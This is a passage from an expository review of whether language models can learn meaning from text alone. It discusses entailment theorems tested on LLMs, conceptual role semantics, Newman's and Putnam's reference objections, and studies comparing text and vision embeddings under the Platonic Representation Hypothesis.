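Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key that lets only those who have it understand the language. They say the result strengthens Bender and Koller's claim about code. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in humans and machines, describes the result as the formal version of Bender and Koller's argument.

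This description overstates the theorem. The learner fails because its evidence is finite, and a learner who had run a thousand of the programs and seen what they printed would fail for the same reason. Running "print small" gives the same information as asking the oracle whether "small" equals "true". The example therefore does not distinguish a learner that has only form from one that has also watched programs run, although Bender and Koller attributed the failure to having only form.

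The standard of success is also strict: Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits no errors. If no program contained a number above a million, the learner could find what it needed with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. A learner that made mistakes only with numbers larger than anybody writes would, for most purposes, know the language. Merrill and colleagues also say that they prove nothing about natural languages.

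They expect natural language to be harder. In their model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, while what "that dog" refers to depends on what is in front of the speaker. They also consider text by many authors with different beliefs. If the oracle answers "same" whenever at least one author would accept two expressions as equal, even infinitely many answers may fail to settle which expressions have the same value. They suggest this may be a natural model of the text that language models train on, which comes from inconsistent sources. However, such an oracle's answers don't reflect how often people say things, which is what a language model learns.

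### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, argue that a model with perfectly accurate probabilities for texts would contain the information needed to determine which sentences entail which others, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote the texts.

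Their simplest version assumes that speakers choose each sentence uniformly at random from those they believe. Anyone who says x therefore believes x. If x entails y, they also believe y, so they are as likely to say y next as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, some people who say x do not believe y, so y follows x less often than a second x does. So x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x".

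Nobody talks like this, so the main theorem uses a more realistic speaker, whom Merrill and colleagues call Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice proposed that people in conversation try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each speaker has a fixed set of beliefs, and every possible set of beliefs has some chance of appearing among the writers of the corpus.
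- Speakers prefer sentences that tell the listener more about what they believe.
- They also prefer sentences that cost less effort, such as short ones, and a sentence costs the same whatever came before it.
- The listener takes in everything the first time, so a sentence that already follows from earlier ones conveys no information.

A speaker with beliefs w who has said x then continues with y with a probability proportional to

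exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y))

where I is the information that y adds, c is the cost of saying it, and α is how much the speaker values information compared with cost.

The test compares adding y with stopping. Stopping conveys no information. If x entails y, then saying y after x conveys none either, so how often speakers do one rather than the other depends only on the costs. The same goes for speakers who have said y and can either repeat it or stop. The costs are the same in both cases, so the two ratios must be equal:

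p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

The first term, p(x, y), is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, while p(x, stop) is the probability that it consists of x alone. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Texts that begin with this pair | Texts that stop after the first sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 500 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
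| I have a cat | I have a cat | 2,000 | 40,000 | 0.05 |
| I have two cats | I have a dog | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| I have a dog | I have a dog | 1,500 | 30,000 | 0.05 |

The score is the natural logarithm of the first ratio divided by the second. For "I have a cat" it is ln(0.05/0.05), or 0, which indicates entailment. For "I have a dog" it is ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1, because people who have mentioned their cats still have a reason to mention a dog.

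*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a correction to the theorem published in 2022. In the 2022 version, the ratios match only if x entails y, but they can also match when y nearly contradicts x. Few speakers then believe both sentences, but those few have a strong reason to add y because it is so informative. The rest never add it, and the two effects can cancel out.

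The test also requires a lot of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying it to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A learner would therefore have to estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen from those it has.

Merrill and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with simulated speakers and an artificial language describing three possible situations. They trained a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two. On average, its scores for entailing pairs were much closer to zero than those for other pairs. Because the simulated speakers followed the assumptions exactly, this is a check on the mathematics more than evidence about people. Merrill and colleagues doubted that real language models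 would do as well, because the test relies on the probability of saying a sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

### The test on real language models

In the 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues tested this on twelve models, the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat have had post-training, and the rest are base models. The test used four datasets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment (RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI), which range from about 2,500 pairs to almost 393,000. They calculated the score only from the probabilities that each model gave to the sentences, and never asked a model whether one sentence followed from the other.

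The measure of success was the percentage chance that the test ranks a random entailing pair ahead of a random non-entailing one, so guessing gives 50. On all four datasets, the probabilities from the largest Llama 2 model separated the two kinds of pair better than guessing and better than a baseline based on sentence length, though far from perfectly. However, entailing pairs tended to have higher test scores than non-entailing pairs, while the theory predicts lower ones. Leaving out contradictory pairs made little difference to this pattern.

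Models that were better at predicting text also did better on the reversed test. Pythia-12B, whose developers saved copies of it during training, improved on the test as training went on, with a sharp rise at around a billion tokens. This suggests that next-token prediction itself produces the sensitivity to entailment.

Merrill and colleagues also built pairs to examine five kinds of entailment separately:

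| Kind | First sentence | Follows | Does not follow | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | I saw James or Olivia | I saw James and Olivia | As predicted |
| Numbers | At least two crops failed | At least one did | At least three did | Mostly as predicted |
| Quantifiers | All the crops failed | Some did | None did | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | Reversed |
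| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | Reversed |

The passives help check whether the test detects more than repeated words. An entailed sentence often repeats words from the first one, and a model could assign it a high probability for that reason alone. But "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each repeat one name, so shared words do not explain why the test can distinguish them.

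The reversal probably occurs because people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and looked for cases where the sixth followed from the first five. After checking the examples by hand, they found that this happened in between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (a collection of news articles) of runs. They estimate that a Gricean speaker would produce such a sentence at most once in about 22,000 times. About 44% of the cases were repetitions, such as a review in which a customer complains that his beer came with a lemon in it and then adds that it was not an orange. About 36% were summaries or conclusions.

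Merrill and colleagues tried two changes to the theory. The first is that speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, a version of the test that repeats the first sentence several times should work in the predicted direction, but it was still reversed. The second is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, and so reduces the effort of stating it. This could produce the reversal, but it does not yet predict which kinds of sentence will show it. They also concede that the models might estimate some probabilities badly, in which case the reversal would not be evidence about how people write.

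The experiment therefore supports the general idea behind the theorem more strongly than it supports the theorem itself. The probabilities that a model learns from text contain information about entailment. But researchers needed labelled examples to find out which way to read the score, and the right way differs between "or" and "some". Anyone with only the probabilities and the original theory would have got most of the answers wrong.

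### What the theorems leave open

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved a more general result that does not assume Gricean speakers. Exact text probabilities determine a relation such as entailment provided that, whenever two ways of assigning meanings to sentences differ on that relation, they also lead to different probabilities for at least one text. This is a weak condition, because what sentences mean affects what people write. But the proof gives no method for working out the relation from the probabilities, and it does not guarantee that a computer could do so.

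The condition applies only to assignments of meaning that disagree about entailment. Two assignments can agree on every entailment and still link words to different things. A community could use "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, with all its other words adjusted so that it produces the same texts as English speakers, with the same probabilities. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" in both communities. A perfect learner would recover that entailment from either set of texts, but could not tell which animal "cat" refers to.

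The tiny programming language has the same limitation. The learner represents 2+2 as 35. This helps it tell that 2+2 and 3+1 have the same value, but it does not make 35 a representation of the number four. If the digits stood for rods of different lengths, and + for laying them end to end, the oracle would give the same answers and the learner would still arrive at 35.

In Bender and Koller's terms, C pairs expressions with conventional meanings. The theorems show that text can carry information about how those meanings are related, which is more than the octopus story suggests. They do not show that text determines which meaning belongs to which expression when several assignments fit equally well. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen say that meaning can be learned from form, but they mean this in an "inferentialist" sense, on which a sentence's meaning lies in what follows from it.

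## Can relations among words fix what the words mean?

The imagined community that says "cat" for dogs is a problem only if the meaning of "cat" has to involve cats. Some philosophers and psychologists think that words get most of their meaning from their conceptual role. On this view, called conceptual role semantics, the meaning of a word or mental state comes from its relations to other words and states, including what may be inferred from it. If so, a model trained on text has access to the relations that give words their meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this view first among the replies to sceptics such as Bender and Koller. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

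### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference is the key to meaning. Many meaningful expressions pick out no object. "Justice" and "wit" are abstract, nobody has built an "aphid-sized accordion", and a "perpetual motion machine" is impossible. People can even reason about a king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, and infer that he would presumably live in the Presidio.

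Piantadosi and Hill's most developed example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the set of referents can't determine the concept. Roughly, people call something a stamp if they pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards were introduced, everyone could tell that a credit card would buy stamps. Piantadosi and Hill take another example, the equation f = ma, from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining them, and people think meaningfully about it with only a vague idea of what force ultimately is.

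These examples show that reference is not the whole of meaning, but they are weaker evidence that a language could do without reference. The aphid-sized accordion does not exist, but aphids and accordions do. The role of "stamp" involves letters and payments, which leaves open what connects those words to actual letters and payments. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role rather than rejecting it, and they agree that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

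In a neural network, a conceptual role would consist of relations among internal states. Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has acquired some of the role of "stamp" once it assigns a high probability to stamps being "affixed" to letters so that they can be "delivered". They also point to the geometry of embeddings, where researchers have found scales from small to big and from safe to dangerous. On this view, nobody can tell what a system means from its training data or design, because these may not reveal the relations among its internal states. This contradicts Bender and Koller's claim to know the answer a priori.

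Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach these roles because human concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that a record of a single changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that moves in several dimensions. Both make it plausible that a learner could recover a hidden structure from text, though anyone studying the moon, like Guerzhoy's astronomers, can already point to it.

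### Inferentialism

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply a more radical theory to language models, the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that meaning comes from the inferences a community of speakers treats as correct. Many of these are "material" inferences, which depend on the content of the words rather than logical form. People go straight from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", whereas a logician would add the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models also learn such inferences directly, from patterns of use.

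The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to theories of this kind, arguing that not every accepted inference belongs to a word's meaning. If people generally infer that brown cows are dangerous, the theory seems to make danger part of the meaning of "brown cow", though neither "brown" nor "cow" contributes it. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following W. V. Quine, that there is no sharp line between truths of meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and truths of fact. A language model learns both kinds of sentence in the same way. This answers the objection, but if every accepted inference counts toward meaning, two people who disagree about brown cows mean different things by "brown cow", and so do two models trained on slightly different text.

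Brandom's own theory also supports text-only models less than this suggests, because it includes perception among the circumstances that make it right to use a word. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge in a footnote that a purely linguistic model may fit only "hyper-inferentialism", a version that leaves perception out. *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, which is otherwise favorable to the approach, says that even inferentialism needs some interaction with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

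### Where the view fits

The view suits logical words best, and Coelho Mollo and Millière made an exception for them. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. But combination alone is not quite enough to fix the meaning. "And" gives true only when both inputs are true, so exchanging "true" and "false" throughout its table produces a table that gives false only when both inputs are false, which is the table for "or". Inference removes the ambiguity, because "A" follows from "A and B" but not from "A or B".

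Relations among words come close to fixing what number words mean. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, describe the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's observation that arithmetic works equally well with any objects that form the right sort of sequence. A role theorist therefore need not worry that rods laid end to end would fit the addition language as well as numbers do. But people also use "three" to count dogs, which requires them to identify the dogs.

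The relations of "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "man" may settle its meaning, but only for someone who already knows what those two words mean. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, argue that language models show how far learning from word distributions can go, particularly for "inferential lexical competence", the ability to relate words to other words, which is different from the ability to apply a word to the right object.

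The view is hardest to defend for words used mainly to pick something out, such as names of people and places, words for colours and smells, "this", "left" and "right". A text may include the statements that the heart is on the left and that most people write with the right hand. These statements connect "left" and "right" to each other and to "heart" and "hand", but they don't show a reader which side is the left.

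### Four words and one relation

Directions make the difficulty easy to count. Suppose a learner knows the words "north", "east", "south" and "west" and which of them are next to each other. North is next to east and west, but not to south. The learner also knows that the words stand for the four directions. There are 24 ways to assign four words to four directions, and eight of them keep every pair of neighbours next to each other:

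| "north" | "east" | "south" | "west" |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | east | south | west |
| east | south | west | north |
| south | west | north | east |
| west | north | east | south |
| north | west | south | east |
| west | south | east | north |
| south | east | north | west |
| east | north | west | south |

Each row is a structural match, a mapping between two sets of items that preserves the relations within each set. The first four rows turn the compass, and the others also flip it over. The relation "is next to" fits every row equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer the first. If somebody shows the learner that "east" is the side where the sun rises, only two rows remain, the correct one and the one that swaps north and south. Showing the learner north as well leaves only the correct row.

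Real text contains far more relations than this, including the one in "the sun rises in the east". A vocabulary as large as English probably has no rearrangement that preserves every relation among its words. One might therefore hope that a sufficiently detailed pattern of words can fit the world in only one way.

There is also a reason to expect relations among words to partly match the world. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) quotes an argument from Søgaard that people use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter these things together. The words therefore end up close together in a model's embeddings, in a pattern that roughly matches how people mentally organise the world and, through that, the world itself. But the paper adds that everyone in the debate agrees such a match does not by itself give words reference.

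### Why a unique match is not enough

The compass example assumed a lot by letting the learner know that the words were about directions. Without that assumption, spring, summer, autumn and winter fit "is next to" just as well, since they also form a cycle of four. Even a spoon, a coin, a key and a button in a drawer can fit. "North" can stand for the spoon, "east" for the coin, "south" for the key and "west" for the button. "Is next to" can then stand for a relation defined to hold between the spoon and the coin, the coin and the key, the key and the button, and the button and the spoon, and between no other pair. Adding verbal descriptions doesn't help either, because "where the sun rises" can stand for a property that only the coin has.

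The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. In a passage that *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* quotes, Russell had written that people can infer only the structure of the world from their perceptions. Newman replied that any collection of enough objects has any structure one likes. Button and Walsh describe the general method as the "push-through construction". Take a relation R on a set of words, and a function f that assigns a different object to each word. Now define a relation on the objects:

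R′ = {(f(a), f(b)) : (a, b) ∈ R}

If each word is paired with a different object, then for any relation R among the words we can define a relation R′ that holds between two objects exactly when R holds between their words. This guarantees a match, so the claim that some relation among things matches the pattern of words means little more than that there are enough things.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that Russell's claim can be read more generously, as saying that someone could know the structure of the relations that objects actually have without knowing which objects they are. Such knowledge is far from trivial, and perhaps a model can learn a great deal of it from text. But it doesn't answer Harnad's question, which is what objects the words are about.

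The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the method to a whole language. Button and Walsh explain it with his example of cats and cherries. Suppose there are exactly as many cherries as cats, and each cat is paired with a cherry. Now let "cat" apply to cherries, and let "asleep" apply to a cherry when its partner cat is asleep. "Some cats are asleep" remains true, because some cherries have sleeping partners. Reinterpreting every other word to match leaves the truth or falsity of every sentence unchanged. The set of true sentences therefore cannot determine what "cat" refers to.

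If Putnam's argument proved that a language model's words are about nothing in particular, it would prove the same about everyone's words, because it applies equally to English as people speak it. Most philosophers conclude that something besides the pattern of true sentences fixes reference for people. One candidate is causation, since cats and not cherries cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that any such proposal is "just more theory", a few more sentences that one can reinterpret like the rest. The usual reply, which Button and Walsh describe and which seems right, is that if causation does fix reference, it does so however anyone reinterprets the word "causation". So standing in the right causal relation to cats would help a text-only model refer to them, but reading about the causal theory of reference would not.

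### Natural relations

Another way to rule out the drawer is to count only some relations. The philosopher David Lewis defended the best-known version, which holds that some properties reflect real similarities among things and that words refer to these properties where possible. Being a cherry is such a property, but being the partner of a sleeping cat is not, so the ordinary interpretation as a whole fits this rule better than Putnam's reinterpretation. The rule is supposed to be a fact about how reference works, whether or not anyone states it.

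This reply excludes the most artificial matches, but not all of them. The cycle of the seasons is as real as the arrangement of the directions, and all eight rows of the compass table use the same natural relation. The reply helps least with the words that Piantadosi and Hill emphasise, since a glass stamp and a scent left by an ant have little natural similarity. It also needs a standard of naturalness. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Newman's question was how to distinguish "important" relations from "trivial" ones, and Russell accepted that choosing between them on pragmatic grounds would be fatal to his view.

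Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, apply a restriction of this kind to data. They compared the word representations of BERT, GPT-2 and OPT models with brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. With the best models, the right word was among the ten candidates nearest to a given scan up to about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance. They argue that Newman's objection does not apply because they compared one specified relation, which items are nearest neighbours, in both the models and the scans.

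They are right that this match is not trivial. But the researchers used about 950 known pairs of words and scans to find it, so they supplied part of the labelling. The scans also recorded responses to words, so the match connects the model to the readers' brains but does not show what connects either one to the things in the stories.

### Matches that a system uses

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, proposes a different restriction. Structural matches are easy to find, he says, so a match makes a state represent something only if the system exploits the match in a way that explains its success at some task. The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells respond to particular places and cells for adjacent places have strong connections. On some models of navigation, a rat finds a short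 route by searching this network, which works because the connections among the cells match the layout of the ground.

Williams divides the requirement into two. One is that the system's processing must respond to the relations in question. Slight differences in colour among neurons might form a pattern that matches something outside the skull, but they would not meet this requirement, because nothing in the brain responds to neurons' colour. For language models, Williams cites an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick examined how a model answers "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the network adds a vector that changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the network was processing "China" produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that the model's processing responds to some relations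 between vectors.

The other requirement is that a system must succeed because its internal structure matches the thing it supposedly represents. Distances in a frog's brain could happen to match distances between asteroids, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies. This requirement is harder to establish for a text-only model. A map of real capitals and a table of which names occur together would usually give the same answers, so the model's match with the world might be a side effect of its match with the text.

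Williams suggests an experiment to test whether a network relies on the structure of the world or on the statistics of text. In text, Australia may occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could move a network's activations closer to the real pattern of capitals or closer to the pattern in text, and see which change improves its performance more. In a similar 2023 study, Chen and colleagues found that a model became worse at naming a city's country when they pushed its activations away from the city's true coordinates. But they did not compare this with a rival structure based on word statistics.

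Williams also needs to define "helps", and he bases the definition on how the model was trained. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and almost nobody heard about it. A base model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed, because its training rewarded probable continuations and people would still be writing "Warsaw". Williams argues that a model with RLHF would fail if it gave the same answer, because its training selected answers partly for being true. A base model could still use a match with real geography to predict text, but Williams leaves it to experiments to determine whether any does.

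His reply is the most promising of those that keep reference, because he says what evidence would count. But he gives up the idea that relations among words are enough to fix meaning. The experimenter has to decide in advance to pair the model's state for "Warsaw" with the city. If they paired it with a cherry and adjusted the other pairings to match, the results would be the same. We can rule out the cherry because Warsaw's being the capital explains why people wrote what the model learned to predict. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the general point that similar structure does not determine what a state represents, and that one also has to look at the state's function.

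The view that function depends on history has another consequence that some people will find unacceptable. Landau and Keren discuss the philosopher Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a perfect copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. On a strict historical theory, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything, because nothing selected them for a purpose. By the same reasoning, a network that received GPT-3's exact weights by chance would print the same sentences, but its states would represent nothing.

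### Doing without reference, or adding links

Arai and Tsugawa accept role without reference. They argue that if one replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training data, the model would probably adopt the new claim, so nothing guarantees a relation between such a model and the world. In their account, truth is what the participants in a conversation, including the raters who give feedback, come to agree on. Newman's and Putnam's objections then don't apply, since there is no reference to fix. Arai and Tsugawa are mostly denying that language has to solve Harnad's problem, rather than solving it. But suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and everyone still believed it was Warsaw. On their account, it would be hard to say what was wrong with answering "Warsaw".

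Piantadosi and Hill do not need to go that far. They say that having the right relations among concepts allows one to determine reference. If these are only relations among words, Newman's construction shows that the claim is false. If they include relations to what things look like and what people do with them, the claim may be true, and the question is again how large Bender's "toe hold" must be. In the compass example, two acts of pointing were enough. But then text alone does not determine reference, and one must still explain why the links themselves connect words to things in the world.

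A text-only model may have such links, since cats are among the causes of the sentences people write about cats. In a footnote, Williams considers whether a model's states carry information about coconuts through the word "coconut". He thinks the main obstacle is that people often write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so the word is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

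## Does the structure learned from text match the structure of perception?

A network trained only on text has never received a picture of a coconut, but its vectors could still be arranged like those of a network trained on photographs. If so, a few labelled examples might be enough to connect the text network's words with pictures, and the "toe hold" Bender described could be very small.

Researchers have tested this by comparing the embeddings that language models produce from text with those that vision models produce from images. The weakest positive result is that the same items have similar relations to one another in both sets of embeddings. A stronger result is that a mapping fitted to some labelled pairs of text and image embeddings also works for new items. The strongest is finding the right pairing without any labelled pairs.

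### How to compare two embedding spaces

There is no point in comparing a text vector with an image vector number by number. One may have 4,000 entries and the other 1,000, and even if the lengths were equal, the tenth entry in one would have nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Researchers instead measure how similar the items are within each space, usually by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Here are invented similarities for four items:

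| Pair | Similarity of the words | Similarity of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| car, boat | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| dog, car | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| dog, boat | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| cat, car | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cat, boat | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The pairs are in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orders. This method, called representational similarity analysis, requires researchers to know already that the vector for "dog" belongs with the dog pictures.

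Now suppose that somebody has labelled only the pictures of the dog, the cat and the car. A researcher can look for a matrix W that turns each word vector x into something close to the matching picture vector y, by minimising this sum over the labelled pairs:

Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The mapping W succeeds if it takes "boat", a word not used to fit it, to a point nearer the boat pictures than any others. The word has to be new because a flexible mapping can fit almost any handful of pairs. A stricter method, Procrustes analysis, restricts W to rotating, reflecting or rescaling the space, which preserves the shape of the arrangement.

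Without any labels, a researcher can try all 24 ways of pairing the four words with the four sets of pictures. For each pairing, they add up the squares of the six differences between a word similarity and the corresponding picture similarity. The correct pairing has the lowest total, 0.08. The next lowest, 0.14, pairs "dog" with cars, "cat" with boats, "car" with dogs and "boat" with cats. The margin is small because swapping the two animals with the two vehicles leaves the pattern of similarities much the same. More items would supply more relations to tell the pairings apart. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reviews work by Roads and Love, who found that the correct pairing becomes easier to detect as the number of concepts grows, although the number of possible pairings also grows very quickly.

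### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Colour is a natural place to look for a match because people can judge how alike two colours look without using their names. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) uses colour as its test case but cautions that a complete match is unlikely, since colour words do more than label what people see and many things besides perception influence language.

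In the best-known and much broader claim, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, texts and images are different shadows of the same world.

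Their main evidence used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, a vision model finds the ten most similar images, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average share of neighbours on which they agree:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Here n is 1,024, k is 10, and N(i) is the set of nearest neighbours of item i. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with OpenLlama, a language model, and DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions. The score was 0.135, which is far above chance but means that, on average, the two models had only between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours in common.

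Huh and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* sets out. They imagine the world as a series of events that people can record in pictures, words or other forms. How strongly two events a and b go together is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance predicts, as dogs and leashes do. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these values would be the same in photographs as in text. Some training methods make the similarities between vectors approximate these values, so with unlimited data and large enough networks, the vector spaces learned from photographs and from text would differ only by a rotation. But many captions could describe the same photograph of a dog, and the caption "a dog"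 fits many photographs. The theory therefore explains why the two spaces should resemble each other somewhat, but it doesn't explain why they should come to match completely.

### How much the two kinds of model agree

Koepke and colleagues' main objection is that 1,024 images are too few. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a red sports car may be the only other car in both models, because nothing else is close. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When they increased the collection to 15 million images, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

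The score for text and images stayed steady when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of items, and so grew with the collection. The models therefore represent roughly the same kinds of thing as similar, but differ in which particular pictures or captions they represent as most similar.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions had simply left out too much by generating captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement between text and image models improved with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It then reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by rank correlation. It reached 83–92% when measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which mainly reflects the broadest differences among items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share a coarse layout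 but organise the details differently. This seems broadly right, although rank correlations within single classes reached 77–85% of the level for vision models, higher than for all the images together.

Model size can also distort the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, on some measures, vectors with more dimensions look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the images, which destroys any real match, and counting only the part of the unshuffled score above the level that shuffled data rarely reach.

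Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the correction leaves the coarse agreement that they also found.

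Whether better language models still match vision models more closely seems to depend on the captions. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia images and found that the earlier trend did not continue among recent models when ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a correlation of 0.46 between a model's test performance and its match with a vision model on those images. The correlation was 0.66 on photographs with careful, detailed descriptions, and still 0.59 after they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Wikipedia's short, noisy captions probably hid part of the trend. But Herbst and colleagues also used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their results do not answer the objection about larger collections.

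On the better descriptions, the neighbour score between text and image models was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. The text-image score was higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, a system trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. Yet CLIP can match pictures with captions, which separately trained models cannot do without a further mapping, so a higher neighbour score does not mean that a system is better at connecting words with pictures.

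*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that vision and language models share "subtle distinctions aligned with human judgments". The models may share some of these distinctions, but the loss of agreement in large collections makes the claim hard to accept as a general description.

### Mappings learned from labelled pairs

If a language model represents visual concepts in a structure even roughly like an image model's, a linear mapping should be enough to carry information from one to the other. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) tests this with a single linear layer, a matrix that converts an image model's output into input for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. Training adjusts the matrix so that GPT-J produces suitable captions. Koepke and colleagues report that a mapping of this kind works with both models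 left unchanged. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) uses linear layers in both directions and finds that leaving the language model unchanged helps it handle new tasks with few or no examples.

These results suggest that a language model learns much of what it needs for describing pictures before it receives any. A matrix can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, but it cannot write English or work out that a leash implies a walk. But a matrix that converts 1,000 numbers into 4,000 has four million adjustable entries, and training on captioned images supplies many labelled pairs. The experiments therefore show that the two spaces are compatible, but not that a small number of links between them is enough.

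A word-learning study by Aho and colleagues, described in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, comes closer to testing that. Their program starts with some known links between words and images. It then receives two new words and two new images, and chooses the pairing in which the words' similarities to the known words best match the images' similarities to the known images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known links and about 90% with 83, and it did better if it learned concepts in roughly the order that children do. Guessing would be right half the time, so the task is much easier than finding one picture among thousands.

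A language model may also have seen some of the labelled pairs already. Web pages give numerical codes for colours, and many texts say that north is at the top of a map. A model that places "north" correctly might be repeating what it read rather than using relations among directions. Rotating the world can distinguish these possibilities, and Patel and Pavlick (2022) included rotated worlds as controls in their tests of directions and colours. For directions, this is an experimental version of the compass example from the discussion of conceptual role. If the experimenter turns the map a quarter turn to the right, "north" is on the right and "east" is at the bottom. A model that has memorised the usual layout will then misplace "east", while one that uses the relations can work out where it belongs after being shown "north" and one of its neighbours.

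### Matching with no pairs

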